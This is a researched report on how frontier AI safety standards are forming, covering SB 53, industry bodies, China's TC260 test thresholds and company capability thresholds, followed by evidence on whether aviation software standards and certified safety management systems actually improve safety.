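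California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, legally binds developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

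The law names no standard and doesn't require a developer to comply with one. A company could explain that it uses NIST's four functions to organise its work and has found no suitable international standard for the rest. It would then have to do what it had promised. However, if a new national standard on frontier risk were written later, it would presumably count without any change to the law.

### Developers as authors

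Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put company safety frameworks into practice, such as how to test for dangerous capabilities. Its members can agree on a method in months because they don't have to convince trade unions or national delegations. Outsiders can contact the Forum but have no say in what it adopts.

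The Frontier Model Forum also brings its members' practices to official bodies. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it asked NIST to draw on emerging practices to write separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, then to feed its zero draft on testing into SC 42. If NIST and SC 42 both agreed, a method that started inside a few companies could become an international standard.

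In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea for a self-regulatory body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a mostly industry-funded organisation to test the most powerful models before release. It would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American brokers. That authority answers to a federal regulator, but the AI body would have no obvious equivalent to answer to. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Companies outside the largest three have the same reason to worry as the makers of plastic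 conduit did.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

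These promises closely resemble Commitment 8, which includes a board committee and internal and external assurance. Meta stayed out of the EU code but has accepted part of the same structure in a text that no regulator can enforce. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US will stick to self-regulation.

### China's numerical limits

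TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, works under government supervision and includes companies and research institutes. In 2024 it issued basic security requirements for generative AI services, which became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Chinese regulators review many chatbots before the public can use them, and developers use the requirements to prepare for this review, even though the text is formally voluntary.

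Unlike the EU code, the 2024 text sets pass marks. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

So a committee can write a performance standard for a general-purpose model. The work is easier because the state has already settled the disputed question of what counts as acceptable. The test is based on a list of risks that starts with violations of "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of personal rights. A model could pass the test and still be able to help someone attack a power grid. TC260 addressed such dangers, including loss of human control, in a governance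 framework it revised in 2025, but the framework sets no comparable limits.

### Have the formal standards bodies started?

Neither ISO and IEC nor CEN and CENELEC appear to have begun a standard on managing the risks of frontier models. SC 42 is working on some neighbouring subjects:

- ISO/IEC 42119-8, a Singaporean proposal, would standardise methods for testing generative AI, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. SC 42 considered it in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).
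- ISO/IEC 25870 would define what information an AI incident report should contain. Slides from NIST show that the work included an analysis of SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so here the laws are influencing the standard.
- A proposal on large language models covers evaluation and risk management, but ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26200* gives a scope that leaves out "proprietary language models". Most of the leading models are proprietary.

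Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the European Commission wanted to test the code of practice before requesting standards for general-purpose models, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting makes sense while methods change every few months, since a standard that takes three years to write could be obsolete by the time it is published. But the code, intended to apply until harmonised standards are ready, may then govern several generations of models.

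The first consensus standard specifically for frontier risk may therefore be American. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join a project at INCITS, an accredited US standards developer. The standard is meant to cover the whole process of managing risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum's director publicly supported the project. INCITS also runs the US mirror committee for SC 42, so it is well placed to propose the finished text as an international standard.

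### How a company's thresholds reached the law

The spread of capability thresholds is the clearest sign that company frameworks are becoming the standard. A developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, then tests each model for them. The Frontier Model Forum dates the first such framework to September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and METR, a non-profit that tests models, set out the general idea. The Forum lists twelve companies that have since published frameworks.

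| Date | Text | What it requires | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | Anthropic defines capability levels and pauses if its safeguards aren't ready for the next one | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | Commitments at the Seoul AI summit | Sixteen companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nobody, formally |
| July 2025 | EU code | Signatories define measurable tiers, including one that the model hasn't reached, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | The Commission, under the AI Act |
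| September 2025 | SB 53 | Large developers publish how they define and assess thresholds, and follow what they publish | California's attorney general |

The resemblance is too close for coincidence, though the order of events doesn't prove copying. Both the EU code and SB 53 also adopted the idea of a company "framework". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) acknowledges that the EU code's chairs drew on industry best practice and providers' experience. They had few alternatives, because hardly anyone else had tried to manage these risks. The idea didn't come from industry alone, since METR also had a part in it.

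The EU chairs made the requirement stricter in some ways. Signatories must add a safety margin, estimate when they will reach the next tier, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework. SB 53 is looser because a developer can comply without promising to stop at any threshold. Neither text specifies the level at which a capability becomes too dangerous.

Under the EU code, two developers could get the same test result and face different obligations, because each sets its own risk tiers. Suppose both run a trial in which novices try to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Four in 100 succeed with a search engine and 12 in 100 with a new model, a threefold increase. The first developer must add safeguards before release because it set its tier at a doubling, while the second needs none because it set its tier at a fivefold increase. Both tiers are measurable and based on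 capabilities, as the code requires. The second developer would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, but the code sets no numerical threshold that would rule that choice out.

Companies' practices can also change what the code requires without anyone rewriting it. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to test models and estimate risk, and most of those methods come from the leading developers. If one of them invents a better test, the others may have to adopt it, but there may be no state-of-the-art method to require for a danger they all neglect.

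*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, treats company frameworks and international risk management standards as potentially complementary. It credits the frameworks with introducing concrete mechanisms quickly. The older standards add established procedures and a wider range of participants. INCITS could combine the two by writing common tiers, so that a threefold increase would mean the same thing for every developer. To do so, its members would have to agree on a threshold that some of their own models might already exceed.

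## Has following a software safety standard predicted safer software?

Airliners that carry software developed under DO-178B, the 1992 version of the aviation standard, have an excellent safety record. That record is the best evidence that a software safety standard works, but nobody has measured how much of it is due to the standard and how much to the industry's caution. Few studies look at the software itself, and the best-known one mostly examined code that hadn't yet been through the standard's checks.

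### The record in the air

In 2011 Rushby could find no crash in passenger service that anyone had attributed to a software error. Daniels reported the same in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and called the result comforting and surprising. Rushby also credits a software-based warning system with largely eliminating accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, which used to account for about half of all aviation deaths.

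The claim is narrow because "software error" excludes programs that correctly carried out a bad requirement. Two people died in the 1993 Warsaw runway overrun, when the software held back reverse thrust as its requirements specified. The claim also excludes software on the ground. In 1997, a Korean Air 747 crashed in Guam, killing more than 200 people. According to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the crash would almost certainly not have happened if a ground system that warns of low-flying aircraft had been configured correctly.

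There have also been near misses. In 2005 the instruments on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur indicated at the same time that the plane was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. A sensor had failed. The unit that read it had recorded the failure, but a software flaw kept the unit from checking the sensor's status again after someone switched the power off and on. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned safely to Perth.

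Even a perfect record would not confirm that software meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, or about 124 million hours of flying if flights averaged two hours. Even if the software never failed dangerously in that time, the earlier formula for test length supports 99% confidence only in a failure rate below one in 27 million hours. Many of the jets in Daniels's count also predate DO-178B, so their record provides little evidence about that version.

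Rushby tried to estimate how well the standard really performs. The software behind the known incidents had run for far less than a billion hours, so he thought the failure rate of recent software might be one in 10 million hours, or worse. He then assumed that the massive testing of whole aircraft could show that flawed software fails less than once in 1,000 hours. In his formula, the failure rate is at most the probability of a flaw multiplied by the failure rate of flawed software:

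10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³

On these figures, software developed to Level A has about a one in 10,000 chance of containing a dangerous flaw. That would be a very good result for a process standard, but the chance would have to be 100,000 times smaller for the process to meet the one-in-a-billion target without testing. All the inputs are rough guesses, and Rushby concluded that nobody knows exactly how well the standard works, or why.

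### Other explanations for the record

Nearly all airliner manufacturers follow DO-178, so there is no comparable group of airliners built without it. The closest comparison is with other industries. The United States had no uniform software standard for medical devices when the National Research Council reviewed them. Faulty software accounted for 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, and almost 80% of those faults were introduced by later changes to the software. The council judged that avionics, the electronics on board aircraft, had done better, but the two industries differ in much more than their standards.

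Rushby lists several differences that could explain aviation's record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and engineers apply the lessons to later designs. A new airliner closely resembles the last one, since major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, so engineers have a good idea of what the software needs to do. The few suppliers mostly have long experience of safety work, so they may follow the purpose of a standard and not only its wording. Boeing and Airbus also work closely with their suppliers, so a problem involving two systems is less likely to be missed.

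Aircraft can also survive many software failures. Designers add backup systems, and regulations forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Pilots are another safeguard, as on the flight from Perth. Daniels suspects that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose, and worries that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails. If they are, equally reliable software could cause more accidents in future.

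Some of these explanations are compatible with the standard having improved safety. In the National Research Council's view, the industry's safety culture probably explains much of the record, but DO-178B may help create that culture by forcing people to pay close attention to detail. Accident investigations also improve safety partly by changing the standards. The standard could therefore help a great deal in aviation but much less in an industry that adopted it without aviation's accident investigators, experienced suppliers or backup systems.

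Rushby saw signs that these conditions were changing. Manufacturers were moving software work to companies with no tradition of safety culture and supervising them less closely. If software failures were as rare at these companies as at the earlier suppliers, that would be good evidence for the standard. But companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders usually learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident.

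### A certificate that did not track security

Computer security allows a better comparison, because some products are certified and others aren't, and people count the flaws found in both. The main scheme is the Common Criteria, under which government-accredited evaluators grade a product's assurance from 1 to 7. As in aviation, higher grades require more documents, more testing and tighter control of development. Commercial products rarely go above grade 4.

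The National Research Council found that evaluated products had no fewer security vulnerabilities than others, and sometimes had more. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars and about three years on a grade 4 evaluation of its Windows 2000 operating system. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half as many critical vulnerabilities in use, even before it was evaluated. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, after its engineers analysed likely attacks and used tools to search the code for mistakes. About 18 months later, Windows Server 2003 passed an evaluation against the same requirements as Windows 2000.

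A customer who compared only the two certificates would therefore have missed a twofold difference in security. The certificates did not reflect this difference because the evaluators mostly examined security features, such as access control, and the documents describing them, while attackers look for mistakes anywhere in the program. The council compares this to judging a building's security by its door locks.

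This evidence also has limits, because the Windows figures come from a committee member who had worked on the comparison at Microsoft, and newer products differ from older ones in many ways. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. Still, the result shows that assurance levels can rise without a matching improvement in the outcome buyers care about. DO-178B requires a much closer examination of the code than a grade 4 evaluation does, so the finding doesn't apply directly to aircraft.

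### What the C-130J study found

In the 1990s, Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted an independent check of the software in the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Analysts used static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They looked for instructions that could never run, variables with no value, and code that didn't match its specification. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) described the lessons from such work, and German published a later version in 2003 in CrossTalk, a US journal on defence software.

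The table gives anomalies per 1,000 lines of code in some of the programming languages. SPARK is a restricted form of Ada designed so that tools can prove things about a program.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26–167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | Not given | 4 | Not given |

About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. At the average rate for Ada, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 2,500 anomalies, about 25 of them relevant to safety. The best results for C and Ada came from automatically generated code.

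German also found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code, and the article became well known for this result. The main extra requirement at Level A is MC/DC, the expensive test-coverage rule. The National Research Council took the result as a sign that this testing does little to reveal the serious defects that remain.

But most of the code hadn't yet been through DO-178B's verification, according to *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. Daniels had led one of the teams of analysts. The project was short of time, so the teams examined the software while its suppliers were still developing it. They also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Martyn Thomas had co-edited the council's report and, in that report, had described the analysed software as certified.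 He replied that the article "certainly misled me".

Daniels was recalling work from more than twenty years earlier, and he acknowledged that some of the software might have been through the full process. His 2014 paper had quoted the finding on Levels A and B without mentioning the problem. He also runs a software safety company, so he has some interest in the standard's reputation. But he was there, and his account explains an otherwise implausible figure, since finished flight software with an anomaly in every second line would hardly work.

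If Daniels is right, we can't use the comparison to judge whether MC/DC testing works, because most of the programs hadn't had it. At most it suggests that suppliers didn't write Level A code more carefully to begin with. Even a study of finished software would have been a poor test of DO-178B as a whole, because that version has 66 objectives for Level A and 65 for Level B. A comparison with Level D, which has 28, would have been a better test, but the analysts left out the lower levels to save money.

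The differences between languages are more credible, because they don't depend on whether testing had finished. Daniels accepts that the SPARK program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program, which had fewer than the average C program. But there was only one SPARK program, and different companies wrote the others, so a low rate could be due to a good team as easily as a good language. Derek Jones, a correspondent in Daniels (2014), *OpenSSL Bug*, found it difficult to read anything into the results because of what the article doesn't report.

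The worst program also provides some evidence in favour of certification, though it is only one case. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the code. The engineer responsible for approving it on the FAA's behalf rejected it, which kept bad software off an aircraft, and the project bought a replacement elsewhere.

### Why nobody has measured the effect

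In 2014 two NASA engineers held a workshop on how to find out whether software safety standards work. Graydon and Holloway (2015) wrote in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that this experiment is unlikely to produce an answer without a plan for collecting data. One obstacle is that people mean different things when they say a standard works. Graydon and Holloway distinguish four meanings, each of which would need its own test.

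| What "works" could mean | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The standard limits doubt about whether the software is safe | Compare failures in service with what certifiers had predicted |
| It prevents particular mistakes | Count those mistakes before and after a revision of the standard |
| It teaches developers good practice, or keeps out incompetent ones | Compare the work of firms before and after they adopt it |
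| It gives certifiers the power to demand changes | Count the designs that they rejected or improved |

The rejected C-130J program would count as a success in the last sense, but it provides no evidence about the first, which matters most to passengers. Some people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build safe software without the standards. If so, the standards mainly help weaker teams, and a study of leading manufacturers would miss that benefit.

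Accident statistics help little with any of these tests. Crashes are so rare that the difference between a good standard and a mediocre one might not show for decades. In the meantime, committees revise the standard, and assessors interpret the same text differently. Careful developers may also both comply more fully and build safer products, in which case compliance and safety would be correlated even if the standard had no effect. Studies of certified firms in other industries face the same selection effect.

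Researchers could learn more from records of defects than from records of crashes, because defects are far more common. But companies fear that if they share these records, competitors will copy their methods or someone will use the records in a lawsuit. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the records and remove the names. Daniels doubted that industry would release data on how DO-178B software performs in service, or even that the data exist.

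He proposed an experiment instead. One team would take an existing program, such as an open-source library, and verify it to Level D. Another would verify the same program to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B and finally for Level A. The researchers would count the defects found and the hours spent at each stage. This would show, at modest cost, what the extra objectives achieve for a given program. It wouldn't show whether developers write better code when they know a strict inspection is coming, which may be one of the main benefits.

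McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to link standards to accidents. Instead, he proposes testing whether each higher level in a standard removes more uncertainty than the level below, first by having experts review the text, then through experiments with students, and finally with company data. He speculates that the European standard for railway software would fail this test. Failing would indicate a serious problem, but a standard could pass and still leave out something important that the experts hadn't thought of.

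Because of these gaps, the National Research Council advised against calling software dependable just because of the method used to develop it. It called claims of extraordinary dependability made on that basis unsubstantiated and "perhaps irresponsible". It said developers should instead state exactly what they claim about the system, how dependable it is and under what conditions, and provide evidence that others can judge. This is in effect a safety case, and it has the same weakness that the Nimrod accident exposed.

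### Requirements that no assessor can check

Researchers can test whether compliance makes software safer only if assessors can tell who complied. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) came across more than 250 software engineering standards but found no evidence that any existing standard was effective. They were more concerned that the wording of most standards would make it impossible ever to find out.

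The main example was a draft of IEC 61508. One clause read, "The source code shall be readable, understandable, and testable." A developer can't tell what this requires, and two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same program. Another clause called for a verification report at the end of each phase. An assessor can easily check that the report exists, but the draft had little guidance on what an acceptable report would contain.

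Fenton and Neil compared a British standard for pushchairs with one for safety-critical defence software.

| | Pushchairs (BS 4792) | Defence software (Def Stan 00-55) |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 28 | 115 |
| On the process | 0 | 88 |
| On people, tools and other resources | 0 | 13 |
| On the product's internal features | 17 | 14 |
| On how the product performs in use | 11 | 0 |

An assessor could check all 28 pushchair requirements objectively. Some concern internal features, but only where engineers understand how the feature affects safety. The software standard had no requirements for how the finished product should perform. Fenton and Neil blamed this partly on the novelty of most software. Engineers have seen enough pushchairs fail to know what to test, whereas a new program may have no close predecessor.

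They didn't think every vague requirement should be dropped. Developers and assessors who agree that readability matters can also agree on a way to check it. For instance, they could ask two engineers who hadn't written the code to explain what each part does, and require a rewrite of any part the two explain differently. That wouldn't capture everything people mean by "readable", but different assessors would be more likely to reach the same verdict.

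DO-178B is more precise than the draft that Fenton and Neil criticised, but evaluators have still disagreed about what satisfies it. In a survey that the National Research Council cites, 76% of respondents said that the approving authorities were inconsistent. One evaluator might be satisfied with a short checklist where another would report many deficiencies based on their own experience, and the text didn't make clear who was right. Regulators responded with extra guidance and training for certifiers. In the same survey, 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did.

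A test that rarely finds errors may still be worth having. Developers may have already removed the errors because they knew the test was coming. The test can also give people a reason to trust the software, and one theory of certification treats this as its main purpose.

### How a good process can justify confidence

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that certifiers don't expect to find faults in finished aircraft software, and would doubt the whole development if they found many. On their account, a standard such as DO-178C gives certifiers confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, and that confidence grows as the software operates without failures.

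Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but p stays the same. If good development justifies a p of 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the software will never fail dangerously, however long the fleet flies. Testing alone could never support that prediction.

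Running without failure adds to this confidence. Suppose certifiers believe that a program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, and that if it has a fault it will fail about once in 10,000 hours. Of 1,000 such programs, 900 would be fault-free and 100 faulty. After 10,000 hours, all 900 fault-free programs and about 37 of the faulty ones (100 × e⁻¹) would have run without failure. The chance that a program that has run that long without failing is fault-free is therefore 900/937, or about 96%.

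For a failure rate of λ per hour and T hours without a failure, the general formula is:

P(fault-free after T hours) = p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λT))

The result depends heavily on how often a faulty program would fail. With the same initial 90%, the table also includes a fault that causes a failure once in 10 million hours.

| Hours without a failure | If a fault shows once in 10,000 hours | If it shows once in 10 million hours |
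|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.961 | 0.900 |
| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.901 |
| 10 million | Practically 1 | 0.961 |

Flight tests and early service can therefore rule out common faults quickly, but they provide almost no evidence about rare ones. The hours of operation also have to resemble later use, as the leap-day example showed.

The example also suggests a way to value a process standard. With the more frequent fault, certifiers who started with 50% confidence instead of 90% would need about 32,000 failure-free hours to reach 96%, not 10,000. Careful development would therefore replace about 22,000 hours of failure-free operation. It would also protect the first passengers by lowering the chance of a failure in the first 10,000 hours from 32% to 6%.

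Nobody knows the failure rate of an undiscovered fault in practice, so Rushby and colleagues use the rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction. They find that if p is above 0.9, the prediction remains good as long as completed flights make up more than a tenth of the total considered. A thousand test flights can support confidence in a total of nearly 10,000, enough for a small fleet to begin service. If nothing goes wrong, those 10,000 can support nearly 100,000, and so on as the fleet grows. Five such steps take the total from a thousand flights to nearly 100 million.

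This is the best explanation so far of how a process standard could justify putting an aircraft into service. It fits what regulators do, but nobody has shown that a p of 0.9 or 0.99 is realistic for Level A software. To estimate p, Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a flawed requirement. The answers would be opinions, although they could be partly checked against service records.

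The theory also requires people to act when a dangerous failure occurs. A single one caused by the software's design reduces p to zero, and the earlier argument for flying no longer holds. "Fault-free" also has to mean that the software behaves safely, not only that it meets its written requirements. Software that meets them all can still be dangerous if the engineers who wrote them misjudged the hazard.

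### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Airlines kept flying the model, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

Both accidents involved a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, and their placement tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions, which could cause a stall. MCAS was meant to push the nose down in those conditions. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered it when it wasn't needed, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The pilots tried to raise the nose but failed.

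MCAS responded to the sensor reading as its designers had intended, although a US House committee found that it fell short of its own design requirements. The more basic mistake was in the hazard assessment, where Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and counter it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The accident crews had faced several alerts and warnings at once, and Boeing's assessment hadn't adequately considered how these would affect their response. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

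An error like this weakens every later step. If engineers expect the pilot to correct a failure, they can rate it as less severe. Regulations then allow it to happen more often, and DO-178C requires less checking of the software. The ban on single failures that could be catastrophic also doesn't apply if nobody has classed the outcome as catastrophic. MCAS depended on a single sensor. The software's developers could have met every objective for the level they were given without discovering that the level was wrong.

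Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. "It was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), called the two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

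The crashes prove that compliance isn't enough for safety, but they don't show how many other accidents it prevented. It is debatable how far the MAX complied. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported that Boeing withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, so the FAA based its approval partly on an incomplete picture. The MAX also shows that aviation's safety record depends on what counts as a software failure. Someone who counts only programs that break their specification can still say that software has caused no such crash, though the distinction would matter little to passengers.

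Boeing employees also carried out part of the approval. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a unit inside a manufacturer check compliance on its behalf. The head of Boeing's unit was also the company's vice-president for safety, security and compliance. Rushby defended an older form of delegation on the grounds that a company's own engineers know its systems best. That defence holds only if the engineers can report a problem without fear and the company passes it on. The committee concluded that FAA oversight had been "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to control.

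Democratic staff wrote the report, but its central finding about pilots' reactions matches the independent NTSB's. Boeing said it had learned many hard lessons and that the revised aircraft had undergone more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing and 1,300 test flights, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The FAA promised to work with lawmakers on the improvements identified in the report.

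More testing of the code against its requirements would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the requirements rested on the same wrong assumption about how pilots would react. But that assumption was easy to test. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning while the other alarms sounded, and timed their reactions. This would have taken days, whereas confirming a failure rate of one in a billion hours takes centuries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing already had some evidence from a simulator, where one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had described the outcome as "catastrophic". The NTSB asked the FAA to require better methods for checking assumptions about pilots' reactions.

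## Do certified management systems improve outcomes in other industries?

Management system standards are easier to study than airliner software standards, because researchers can compare thousands of certified firms with thousands of similar uncertified ones. Nearly every airliner follows the same software standard, which leaves no comparison group. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same template as the current standards for quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and workplace safety (ISO 45001), so studies of injuries and pollution at certified firms are the closest statistical evidence on what an AI management certificate might achieve.

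### Were certified firms safer to begin with?

Firms choose whether to seek certification, and well-run firms may be more likely to do so. If certified firms were already safer than uncertified ones, the difference is a selection effect that the certificate didn't cause. The invented figures below show injuries per 100 workers per year.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that became certified | 4 | 3 | −25% |
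| Factories that didn't | 6 | 5 | −17% |

Someone who looked only at the year after would see 40% fewer injuries at the certified factories. But they started with a lower rate, and the uncertified factories improved too, perhaps because everyone was buying safer machines. A "difference-in-differences" comparison sets one group's change against the other's:

(3/4) ÷ (5/6) = 0.9

The remaining fall of 10% is the estimated effect of certification. Researchers usually combine this method with matching, which compares each certified factory with uncertified ones of similar size, industry and past record.

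Neither method completely removes selection bias. A new director might apply for a certificate and also replace the most dangerous machines. Injuries would fall, but no database would show that the director would have replaced the machines without the certificate. A firm may also improve while it prepares for its first audit, and a comparison that starts on the day of certification would miss that improvement.

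### Workplace injuries

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies to see how adopting ISO 9001 affected workers. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries didn't. ISO 9001 concerns quality rather than safety, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising. The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. ISO 9001 may have caused some of that, but such broad success suggests that the adopters had advantages the matching didn't account for.

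OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 replaced in 2018, was a standard for safety itself. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. The certified sites, roughly 300 according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*, had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites even before certification. Viswanathan and colleagues used matching and difference-in-differences to account for this, and estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20%.

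A customer choosing a supplier benefits from both parts of that result, because a certificate that merely attracts safe firms still helps to identify them. A legislator who wants to make certification compulsory can rely only on the 20%, because a certificate that every firm must hold no longer separates the careful firms from the rest.

Certifiers have publicised the study, and Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* presents the results as applicable to safety management systems "across the board". Danish data make that hard to accept. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the workplaces that would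 later be certified than at the matched ones. Three years after certification, the difference was almost the same, at 15%. For all reportable accidents, they found no reduction at three years.

If certification had cut severe accidents by a further 20%, the risk would have ended up about 31% lower than at the matched workplaces. That is outside the study's 95% confidence interval of 3% to 25% lower, though the starting figure is uncertain too. Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces may choose certification, or that workplaces may improve while preparing for it. If preparation explains the gap, the standard did prevent accidents, but before certification. The data can't separate the two explanations. To do that, a study would have to follow firms from the day they decided to apply.

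The largest samples come from Canada, where several provinces run a safety certification programme called the Certificate of Recognition (COR). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 others. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system…* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) did the same in Ontario with 346 certified firms and 310 others. The table shows how much more injury rates fell at the certified firms than at the others.

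| Type of injury | Alberta, 2000–2015 | Ontario, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker loses time from work | 14% | 28% |
| Disabling | 3% | Not measured |
| High-impact | Not measured | 20% |
| No time lost | Not measured | No difference |

The gap between Alberta's two figures suggests that part of the 14% may reflect how firms handled injuries rather than how many they prevented. If a roofer hurts their back and the firm gives them a desk job the next morning, the injury counts as disabling but does not add to the lost-time rate. The Ontario result is harder to explain this way, because high-impact injuries fell as well, and relabelling alone would have raised the rate of injuries with no time lost.

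But in Ontario, Macpherson and McLeod found a benefit only in construction, and none in small firms. They warn that unmeasured selection may explain part of the effect in construction. In Alberta, too, the version of the programme for small employers worked less well than the standard one.

*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a 2021 South Korean government survey to match 652 certified manufacturing workplaces with 652 uncertified ones. The certified workplaces scored higher on management's commitment to safety, workers' participation and how far safety was part of normal business, but they didn't differ significantly in injuries or deaths. Joo and Baek think firms may often use the certificate as a symbol. The data don't really show that, because most of the workplaces had fewer than 50 employees and very few injuries to compare. The certified ones averaged 0.24 injuries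 and the others 0.33, a 27% difference that could be chance or a real benefit. A single survey also can't show which workplaces were safer before certification.

Measuring attitudes is different from measuring injuries. Safety representatives answered the questions about commitment, and people who have just helped their employer earn a safety certificate are likely to rate its commitment highly.

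Reviewers haven't resolved the disagreement. *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* (Vitrano and Micheli, 2024) lists twelve publications that report benefits from safety management systems and ten that report no reliable effect. One of the favourable studies, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), followed 211 American manufacturers and found larger gains where operations were more complex and more tightly linked. None of the research in the review suggests that certification makes workplaces more dangerous. Most of these results are consistent with an average benefit between zero and 20%, with large differences between industries and firms.

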